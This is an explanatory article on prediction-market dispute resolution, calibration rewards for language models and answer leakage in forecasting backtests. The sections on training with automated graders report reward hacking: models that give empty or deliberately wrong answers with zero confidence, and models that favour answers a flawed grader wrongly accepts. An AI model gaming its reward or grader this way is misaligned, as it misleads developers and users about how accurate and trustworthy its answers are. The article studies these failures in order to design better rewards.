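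Voters are also forecasting how the others will vote. Suppose a voter is 80% sure that no is the right answer, but thinks yes has a 90% chance of winning. If the penalty for voting with the minority is $100, she expects to lose $10 by voting yes and $90 by voting no. Her opinion about the right answer helps her avoid the penalty only if it helps her predict the other votes. Peer prediction has the same weakness.

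UMA defends the penalty as a way to push voters towards the correct outcome. The penalty can do this when the answer is obvious, because each voter expects the others to see it too. When the wording is ambiguous, voters have to look for other signs of how the majority will vote. One is the position of UMA.rocks, a startup that lets holders pool their tokens and have a committee vote for them. It accounted for 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and some traders use its position to predict the result.

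### Voters with money on the result

Token holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. Using public blockchain records, the Journal linked at least 60% of the previous year's active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. In most disputes, more than half the votes came from the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold cryptocurrency).

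These figures show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that any ruling was wrong. A voter with a conflict may have held very few tokens, or voted the way a neutral person would have. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money.

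The penalty does little to restrain a large voter. Suppose she would lose $1,000 for voting with the minority and holds contracts that would pay $100,000 if the market resolves yes, but she thinks no is correct. Voting yes costs her at most $1,000, and it costs her nothing if her vote decides the result, because she is then in the majority. She therefore expects to gain by voting yes if there is more than a one in a hundred chance that her vote is decisive. A small voter almost never has that much chance of deciding the result, so it matters that so few wallets cast most of the votes.

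A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of the company's contracts go to a UMA vote. In that figure, a contract with a few hundred dollars on it counts the same as one with $100 million. If the total includes contracts that settle automatically from a price feed, the share is higher among those that need human judgement. When the Journal's article appeared, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had already led to disputes in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

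### A bitcoin sale that came to light too late

One disputed contract paid a dollar if Strategy, the bitcoin-holding company formerly known as MicroStrategy, sold any of its bitcoin by May 31, 2026. After the deadline, the company disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. In June, the UMA voters settled the contract as no.

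Two traders who had bought yes, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court on July 3. ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* summarises their complaint. They allege that after Strategy sold bitcoin, Polymarket added a clarification that changed the question from whether Strategy sold by the deadline to whether anyone had publicly confirmed a sale by then, and that it kept trading open afterwards. Under Polymarket's own rules, a clarification can't change the fundamental intent of a question.

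The probability that an event happens can be very different from the probability that evidence of it appears by the deadline. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance of a sale by the deadline, and that half of such sales would become public in time. The contract is then worth 30 cents if only the sale matters and 15 cents if the sale must also be public. If she thinks the voters are 60% likely to require publicity, whatever happens, it is worth 21 cents. Asking whether evidence will appear by a certain date is reasonable, and was the best way to ask about the secret weapons programme, but traders need to know from the start that this is the question.

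Wood and Bush want a dollar for each of their yes contracts, plus damages. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They also named Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, as a defendant. News outlets had reported no ruling by early October 2026. The first issue may be whether a court will hear the case. *Polymarket Says Hidden Sports Bets Suit Must Be Arbitrated* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in a separate suit over sports bets, the company argued that its terms of use require users to take their claims to private arbitration.

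### What counts as a permanent peace?

A much larger dispute followed within weeks. On the weekend of June 13–14, 2026, the United States and Iran announced an agreement to end their war. By Monday, people had traded more than $345 million on whether and when the two countries would make peace, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). Someone had proposed a "yes" resolution on Sunday night, and token holders objected at once.

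The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) describes the contract with a June 15 deadline, which alone drew more than $120 million. The rules required an agreement to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Traders who had bought yes pointed out that both governments had publicly confirmed a deal. Those who had bought no replied that the deal included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and US sanctions to later talks. On June 17, with voting still under way, more than 99% of the voting power backed yes. That day, Donald Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, the United States would go back to "dropping bombs on their head".

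The contract settled as yes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт*, a Russian-language report from Israel, puts total bets on the question at nearly $480 million. One losing trader calculated that seven wallets held more than half the votes in a ballot with 565 participants. The losers also identified at least three wallets that had bet on yes and voted for it, and said they intended to go to court.

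Three wallets with a stake in the outcome can't have changed the result of a 99% to 1% vote unless they held about half the tokens. The near-unanimity is weaker evidence that yes was right, because voters who expected yes to win had a financial reason to vote yes. Before June 15, traders needed to forecast whether the governments would announce something that the voters would accept as permanent, so the price didn't measure the chance of a lasting peace.

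### Clearer rules or a different judge

Better wording would have prevented at least the Strategy dispute. The contract could have specified that it paid if any filing published by the end of June reported a sale in May, or that it paid only if such a filing appeared by May 31. "Permanent" is harder to define. A rule that required a signed treaty with no expiry date would be easy to apply, but treaties can fail, so readers would learn less from the price about whether the fighting would stop for good. A rule that required a year without attacks would come closer to measuring that, but it would lock up traders' money for a year.

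Even a simple word like "suit" can make a contract hard to resolve. In July 2025, a $242 million contract on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July settled as no after several disputes. Many onlookers thought this was factually wrong, according to Protos' *Crypto traders ‘talking to lawyers’ over Polymarket’s Zelenskyy suit bet*.

The investor Nic Carter told the Journal that Polymarket should decide disputes itself. The company would then have to answer for its rulings, though traders would still be forecasting how it would read its own rules. A ban on voting by people with bets would be hard to enforce, since most voters are anonymous. One voter, who calls himself Scout, openly defended voting with a bet at stake. UMA.rocks had dismissed him from its committee over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He argued that voters without a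 bet spend "five minutes max" on research, while those with money at stake look for the best answer. Voters do need a reason to do the work, but a bet on yes also gives them a reason to favor yes. Instead, a trusted panel could recheck a random sample of rulings, and voters could be paid according to how well they agree with it. This would reward research without giving voters a stake in either answer.

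A language model has no bets of its own and can read the evidence in minutes, but it would have to be extremely accurate to settle every contract. If 0.2% of contracts go to a vote, a model that gets 1% of contracts wrong would make five times as many mistakes as there are votes. It makes more sense to let a model propose outcomes and let people object, or to use it only for disputes. The disputed contracts are the hardest ones, so a high score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how a model would do on them. The poor results of the language-model judges on Chatbot Arena are also weak evidence, because picking the better of two answers is a different task. A fair test would use past disputes, with the right answers decided by people who neither traded nor voted.

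If the company announces which model will resolve the market and what instructions it will get, traders can run the model themselves before they buy. They can also publish articles designed to influence its answer. The price then estimates what the model will answer.

### Letting the evidence settle the question

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market that settles on material the traders supply. Their main example is which of several language models is best at some task. Traders bet on the models and can also submit test questions with answers. The market closes when it has collected a fixed number K of questions, and each model's score is the share it answered correctly. A lottery then picks the winner. With two models, A wins with probability

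exp(score of A/τ) / [exp(score of A/τ) + exp(score of B/τ)],

where τ, which they call the temperature, controls how much the scores matter. The higher the temperature, the closer the lottery is to a coin toss.

The lottery limits what a trader can gain by submitting only the questions that suit her bet. Hossain and colleagues proved that a trader with M questions can change the models' winning probabilities by at most M/(τK) in total by withholding some of them. With two models, each probability therefore moves by at most half that amount. The table gives the limit for a trader who holds 5% of the questions, and the tradeoff required to achieve it.

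| Temperature τ | Most she can move A's chance of winning | A's chance if it scores 80% and B scores 40% | A's chance if it scores 100% and B scores 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 percentage points | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 percentage points | 69% | 88% |
| 1 | 2.5 percentage points | 60% | 73% |

At a temperature of 1, a market price of 60% may mean that everyone knows A is far better. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can read the scores directly and use the lottery only to pay traders, provided that traders have submitted everything they know. Before setting the temperature, the organiser still has to guess how much evidence the largest trader will hold. People who work together count as one trader, so ten allies with 5% each could move A's chance by up to 25 points even at a temperature of 1.

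Traders earn money for evidence and for good forecasts. The payment is based on the logarithmic rule, scaled by a multiplier that falls as the market collects better evidence. If the price of A is 0.5 and a trader's questions lower the multiplier from 100 to 98 without changing the price, she earns 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, whichever model wins. At a price of 0.9, the same questions would earn her only 0.65 on average, so traders earn the most for evidence when the market is most uncertain. With a high enough temperature, a trader can gain at most a tiny amount by hiding evidence or misreporting her belief.

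The theorem covers traders who withhold genuine evidence, but not those who invent it. Hossain and colleagues rule out using other traders as checkers because a checker with a bet would approve only what helps her, which is also why UMA's critics object to interested voters. Hossain and colleagues propose that a language model accept or reject each submission. Traders can then bid money for the right to challenge a decision, and the winning bidder writes a counter-argument. The model decides again, and the challenger loses her money if the decision stands. A trader who knows the model is wrong still has to judge whether a counter-argument would change its decision, and Hossain and colleagues concede that the model remains a central point of failure.

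The method suits questions where each piece of evidence clearly supports an option or doesn't, and where more evidence gives a better answer, such as test questions for language models. It doesn't suit the Iran dispute, because both sides were reading the same memorandum and disagreed about what "permanent" meant.

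## What do language models learn from automated graders of their confidence?

Developers who train a language model to state its confidence need far more graded answers than people can supply. In one experiment below, a model answered 20,000 questions 32 times each, or 640,000 answers in all. Programs and other language models grade the answers, and the confidence the model learns to state depends on their grades, including the wrong ones.

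Language models usually learn from automated graders through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a formula gives each one a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-reward answers more likely. Most developers set the reward to 1 if the grader accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. Under that reward, a wild guess never scores lower than declining to answer, and nothing encourages the model to indicate how sure it is.

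### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If z is 1 when the grader accepts the answer and 0 when it rejects it, the model earns

z − (q − z)².

Write m for the chance that the grader accepts the answer. The expected reward is

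m − m(1 − q)² − (1 − m)q² = 2mq − q² = m² − (q − m)².

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence m, which gives an expected reward of m². For an answer with a 70% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 0.7, 0.45 if it states 0.5 and 0.40 if it states 1. Because m² rises with m, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer the grader is most likely to accept.

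*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward by considering readers with different confidence thresholds. Each reader sees an answer only if the model's stated confidence q is at least the reader's threshold t. The model earns 1 if the reader sees a right answer, −1 if the reader sees a wrong one, and 2t − 1 if the answer is withheld. For a cautious reader, with t near 1, withholding an answer earns almost as much as showing a right one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2qz − q², which equals the formula above because z is always 0 or 1.

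Wu and colleagues had first tried a more direct method. They put a threshold t in the prompt and scored a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Under this rule, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, but it largely ignored the threshold and often refused to answer even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

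Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose tomorrow's weather, a language model chooses both its answer and its stated confidence. It can therefore pick an answer whose correctness is easy to predict, and the easiest to predict is one that is certainly wrong.

Under a Brier penalty alone, an honest model whose answer has probability m of being accepted has an expected reward of −m(1 − m), which is −0.21 when m is 0.7. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 gets 0, the highest possible reward. Adding a reward for correctness prevents this if it is large enough relative to the penalty. The table shows the best expected reward for a genuine attempt under four schemes, in all of which a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets 0.

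| Chance of acceptance m | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss at equal weight, giving up scores higher than trying when m is below about 0.65. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 0.5.

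Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which schemes avoid the problem. Suppose a scheme gives a reward of f(q) for a right answer with confidence q and g(q) for a wrong one, and honest confidence is optimal. If f(q) is never below g(q), a better answer always gets at least as much reward as a worse one. This condition only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence. The single Brier penalty meets it. The log-loss scheme does not, because at a confidence of 0.2 a right answer gets −0.61 and a wrong one gets −0.22.

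Damani and colleagues confirmed the simplest case by experiment. After training a model to answer questions, they continued training it with the Brier penalty alone. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

One experiment tested log loss on a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to guess the next draw, or it could give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Trained on correctness minus log loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and scored 0%. Trained with the Brier penalty, it guessed right 34.4% of the time. But with the log-loss reward on ordinary questions, accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 59.5%, and the model showed no sign of giving up.

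Tan and colleagues did find it on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen 2.5, a three-billion-parameter language model, on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing. The hard questions lacked more of the evidence. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
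| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. It replaced some of them with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

The theory is worse at predicting when a model will find this strategy. On one set of maths problems, both the log-loss reward and the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, the log-loss reward only lowered accuracy on the hard problems from 32% to 27%, although giving up would have earned a higher reward on most of them. Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size.

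A developer can remove this incentive by using the single Brier penalty or by cutting the log loss to about a fifth of its weight, which kept accuracy near that of ordinary training in experiments by Tan and colleagues. Another option is to train only the part of the output that states the confidence. When Damani and colleagues did this with the Brier penalty, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

Rewards that pass the test can still penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One scheme that Tan and colleagues studied gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If m is 0.7, the best report is still 0.7, but stating 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. The Brier penalty lowers it by 0.04 in either case. A model that hasn't fully learned to make the best report therefore tends to end up more cautious under the first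 scheme. Although that scheme passes the test, it also cut accuracy on easy problems in one of the maths sets from 53% to 33%.

### How well the confidence reward works

To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between the confidence and the share of accepted answers in each group, and average the gaps. An error of 0.37 means the stated confidence is off by 37 percentage points on average.

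Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA, questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. A program accepted an answer only if its text matched the reference answer exactly. They trained a second version on 15,000 maths problems, graded by math-verify, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on BeyondAIME, 100 harder problems. The BeyondAIME answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check them. The table compares the confidence reward with ordinary training for accuracy.

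| Test | Calibration error, accuracy reward | Calibration error, confidence reward | Accuracy, accuracy reward | Accuracy, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Six unfamiliar test sets, same models | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Maths (Damani and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| AIME 2024 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.03 | 70.5% | 75.5% |
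| BeyondAIME (Wu and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.18 | 36.1% | 39.5% |

Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of the error measure, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the others. AIME has only 30 problems a year and BeyondAIME has 100, so the small gains in accuracy on them may be luck. The gains in calibration are much larger. After ordinary training, Damani and colleagues' model nearly always stated a confidence above 90% on HotpotQA, which was useless for telling accepted answers from rejected ones. With the confidence reward, an accepted answer had a higher confidence than a rejected one 69% of the time.

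Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement in calibration came from the reward or from the prompt, which told the model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a number. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the model trained with the confidence reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, but shortened its output by more than half. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

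A cruder reward improved calibration much less. When Damani and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one, the calibration error was 0.31. Such a reward only teaches the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above one half.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did not use reinforcement learning. In their method, the model writes its answer and then assigns a probability to each confidence from 0 to 100. The loss is the average squared error of those confidences, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model would write 90 half the time and 50 the other half, and the answer is wrong. The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.53. Li and colleagues proved that the lowest expected loss comes from putting all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. The method scores the confidence after the answer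 is written, so the loss does not reward the model for choosing a bad answer.

Training on HotpotQA, with each answer marked right or wrong, reduced three models' calibration error on new HotpotQA questions. The error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, and only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B didn't improve on school maths problems, which weren't part of the training.

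All these methods are weak on unfamiliar questions. Wu and colleagues' model, trained only on maths, got 5.8% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Training cut its calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46, but because the model was nearly always wrong, an error that large means it was still badly overconfident. Wu and colleagues point out that Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar error of 0.45. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an error of 0.10 on the same questions.

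A model can look well calibrated on one test set by luck, and averaging over several test sets can hide this. On a set of common-sense questions, all the models of Damani and colleagues were right about 90% of the time. The ordinary model looked well calibrated there because it states 85% to 100% confidence on almost everything.

If a question has only one right answer, the confidences that a model attaches to different answers should add up to at most 1. When the model with the confidence reward was asked the same question several times, its confidences in the different answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but also to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions.

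Wu and colleagues also tested using the critic as a source of confidence. The critic is a second network in their training algorithm that predicts the reward each answer will get. On BeyondAIME, its predictions had a calibration error of 0.06, lower than the 0.18 for the model's own statements. On SimpleQA the critic did worse, with an error of 0.67 against 0.46. It had learned to predict the marks on maths problems, and this skill transferred poorly to SimpleQA's factual questions.

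### How often the graders are wrong

All these figures compare confidence with the grader's marks. A calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA means the model has learned, to within about three percentage points, how often its text will match the reference exactly. If the reference is "New York City" and the model writes "New York", the grader rejects it. A model trained on many such cases should learn to state confidence below its true accuracy.

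The studies handled grading errors in different ways, mostly by avoiding questions that are hard to grade. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors in maths could be large enough to make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which they say a program can check almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues assume in their theory that every question has a well-defined set of right answers, and they warn that grading errors may affect the confidence that a model learns. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to rate individual claims within its answers. They used GPT-5 to judge which claims were right, and calculated their results for claims as if its judgments were always correct.

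Damani and colleagues trained their model with exact-match grading, but on four of the six unfamiliar test sets they used another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to compare the answers with the references. Llama probably accepted differences in wording that an exact match would reject. That would make a model trained on exact matches look underconfident, so the change of grader is unlikely to explain the overconfidence they found on those sets.

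Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis of a maths training set in which more than 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were right. The false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected, also depends on how many answers the checker accepted. Suppose it accepted 500 of 1,000 answers and all 500 were right. If 38% of the other 500 were also right, the checker missed 190 of 690 right answers, or about 28%. A model that couldn't tell which right answers the checker would miss would learn to state 50% confidence in answers that were right 69% of the time.

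Language models that act as graders also err in the other direction and can be fooled into accepting wrong answers. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which popular models accepted between 35% and 66.8% of the wrong answers they graded.

### When the wrong answer pays better

If a grader errs equally often on all answers, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and only its stated confidence is inaccurate.

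The grader's errors matter more if they depend on the answer. Suppose the model can choose between two answers. The first is right 70% of the time and accepted 70% of the time. The second is right 20% of the time but accepted 80% of the time, because the grader tends to accept answers of that kind.

| | Chance of being right | Chance of acceptance | Best confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
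| Better answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Convincing answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The model earns more by giving the convincing answer and stating a confidence of 0.8. Stating 0.2, the true chance that the answer is right, would earn only 0.28, so training pushes the stated confidence up. For the convincing answer to be accepted 80% of the time, the grader must pass at least 75% of its wrong versions. At the top of the range that Cai and colleagues cite, the grader would pass 66.8% of them. The convincing answer would then have a 73% chance of acceptance and earn 0.54, still more than 0.49.

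An ordinary accuracy reward would also favour the convincing answer, by 0.8 to 0.7, so the confidence reward doesn't create this problem. It does make the problem harder to notice, because a developer who uses confidence to find doubtful answers will find this one among those that seem reliable.

Training can also teach habits that suit only the grader used in training. One of Damani and colleagues' maths models often worked out the right answer to a non-maths question, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. During training, every right answer had been a number. Telling the model in the prompt not to do this raised its accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 43.8% to 49.8%. The model had first trained on 500 worked examples, and the versions that skipped this stage didn't have the habit, so the numerical answers can't be the only cause.

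### Training with a grader that makes mistakes

Cai and colleagues tried to correct for the grader's mistakes during training. Their models earned a reward only for right answers and didn't state a confidence. If the grader's error rates are constant, its mistakes don't change which answer earns the most in that setting, but they make the rewards less informative and learning more erratic.

Like a surrogate score, Cai and colleagues' first method replaces the mark z with (z − A)/(1 − A − B), where A and B are the false positive and false negative rates. When they deliberately gave it wrong rates, the method still worked if the estimates were too low but did worse if they were too high, because high estimates make the denominator smaller.

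The second method needs only B. The training program gives every accepted answer a weight of B and every rejected answer a weight of B − 1. A positive weight makes an answer more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. Suppose B is 0.2, so the grader accepts a right answer 80% of the time. A right answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero. If A is 0.1, a wrong answer has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, or −0.7. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely.

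The program estimates B as it runs. It sends a random sample of the rejected answers to a second grader, a small language model called TinyV. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 500, and the program sends 50 of the rejections to TinyV, which overturns 10. Since the program sampled one rejection in ten, it estimates that the checker wrongly rejected 100 answers. It treats the 400 accepted answers as right, so B is about 100/(400 + 100), or 20%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, and it relies on TinyV's verdicts, which can also be wrong.

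Cai and colleagues tested this on four small models, using six sets of maths problems. The table shows the average share of problems each model solved.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as grader | Checker with appeals to TinyV | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
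| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The language model was a worse grader than the rule-based checker for all four models, and training on its grades made Llama-3.2-3B less accurate. Simply accepting TinyV's reversals helped only one of the four. The correction improved on the checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, a modest gain given that some of the averages vary by about a point between runs.

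The correction helped much more in a simulation where the grader made more errors. Cai and colleagues made the grader accept 20% of wrong answers and reject either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 17.6% of the problems after training, fewer than before. With the second method it solved 31.9%, although the method assumes a single error rate for all answers.

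In theory, the first method would also work for a confidence reward if the grader's error rates were the same for every answer, because the result would be a surrogate score. But a correction based on average error rates can make the problem worse for the convincing answer. The grader accepts that answer with probability 0.8, so if A is 0.1 and B is 0.2, its corrected mark averages (0.8 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1. The model would then do best to state 100% confidence in an answer that is right 20% of the time. Before using the correction on confidence, a developer would need to know whether the grader's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of answer.

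### A judge that pays in probabilities

A grader that can output only yes or no discards information. If it assigns one answer a 55% probability of being right and another 99%, it accepts both and gives them the same reward. It could instead use the probability itself as the reward, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a model with such a judge, a language model with about 26 billion parameters built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a problem and a response, without the reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They ask it twice, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and average the two probabilities because the order can affect the result. They then adjust the average with a formula whose two parameters they had fitted to 1,024 labelled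 answers from other models and kept fixed during training.

They used the result to train Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 competition maths problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. The same training with marks based on the reference answers gave 76.9%. Earlier work had found that Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards, so they also trained a version with rewards set by coin toss. It gained only 0.65 points, which could be chance. This is good evidence that the judge's marks caused the improvement.

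Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the judge's ratings of 25,600 answers from training with the reference answers and found a calibration error of 0.074. Another judge used the same language model and labels but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions, and its error was 0.141. The gap between the first judge's ratings and the truth stayed steady throughout training, so they found no sign that the model being trained was learning to exploit the judge. However, training lasted only 100 steps, and a longer run would give the model more opportunity to find the judge's weak points.

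The judge was less reliable on difficult problems. On the 1,758 problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were right. Training with the judge on only these problems still raised accuracy on MATH500 to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the reference answers, a difference that could be chance.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained their model to be accurate, not to state its confidence. If a developer replaced z with the judge's probability in the confidence reward 2qz − q², the model would maximize its expected reward by stating the average probability the judge gives to answers of that kind. On the difficult problems, a model that couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would learn to state 28% when it was right 17% of the time. Before training on problems of that difficulty, the developer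 could label some answers to them and refit the two parameters.

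## What goes wrong when AI forecasters are scored only on resolved questions?

Developers who train a language model to forecast world events want quick feedback, so they mostly use questions that already have answers. Suppose that in 2026 a developer collects questions of the form "Will X happen by 2030?" and keeps only the ones that have resolved. If X hasn't happened yet, the question is still open, so the answer to every question the developer keeps is yes.

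If 100 such questions each have a 0.3 chance of a yes, we can expect 30 of the events to happen. Suppose 15 of them happen before the developer's cut-off, and the developer scores only those 15 questions. As in the weapons programme example, a = 0.5 and b = 0, so the best report is 1. An honest report of 0.3 has a Brier loss of 0.49 on every scored question, and a report of 1 has none.

A real collection also includes questions whose deadlines have passed. Suppose the developer adds 100 of these, also with a 0.3 chance each, and 30 resolved yes. The set now has 115 questions and 45 yeses, so a model that ignores deadlines learns to forecast 39%. A model that uses deadlines scores better by forecasting 30% when the deadline has passed and 100% when it hasn't. If people then ask it about events with 2030 deadlines, it will forecast 100% for all of them.

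### How the answers leak

In backtesting, researchers ask a model to forecast, as if from some past date, events whose results they already know. If they include only resolved questions, a question's presence in the test can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already grade our answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. In other cases, the answer must be no. Suppose somebody had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question is being scored in 2025 can rule out yes, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

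They found such questions in published test sets. One set contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another set were trivial for the same reason. If an honest forecaster would have said 30% on these questions, spotting the leak would improve the average Brier loss by about 0.019 on the first set and 0.049 on the second. Gains of that size matter when good forecasters' scores are close. In 2025, for example, the best language model on one major benchmark trailed the superforecasters by 0.020.

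Questions written from news articles can also give away their answers, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One such set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the questions alone. According to their appendix, it got up to 80% right on four-option questions from this set, where guessing gets 25%. Their main text gives a similar figure for yes-or-no questions. The model got only 55% right on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, where guessing gets 50%.

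Search engines also return later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they found a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when the dates are correct, today's search engine ranks old pages by their current importance. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned mostly pages about American politics.

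A model's training data may also include information from after its stated cut-off. OpenAI's GPT-4o normally answered as if its data ended in October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This isn't proof, since newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October and the model may have guessed the day. A model's release date is a safer limit on how recent its training data could be than its stated cut-off.

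Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these leaks inflated any published result. Models may not have exploited the leaks, and if all models exploited them equally, the rankings would stay the same.

### Writing the questions first

An evaluator can avoid the early-yes problem by writing questions before the events and waiting until every deadline has passed to score the forecasts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company FutureSearch that uses language models to do this.

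The system started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. A program with web search drafted one to seven questions from each text, and another rewrote them with exact criteria, which gave 14,073 questions. Other programs rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether a program could later find the answer. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. They generated the questions around the end of September 2025, set deadlines between 15 October and 31 December, and resolved them in January 2026.

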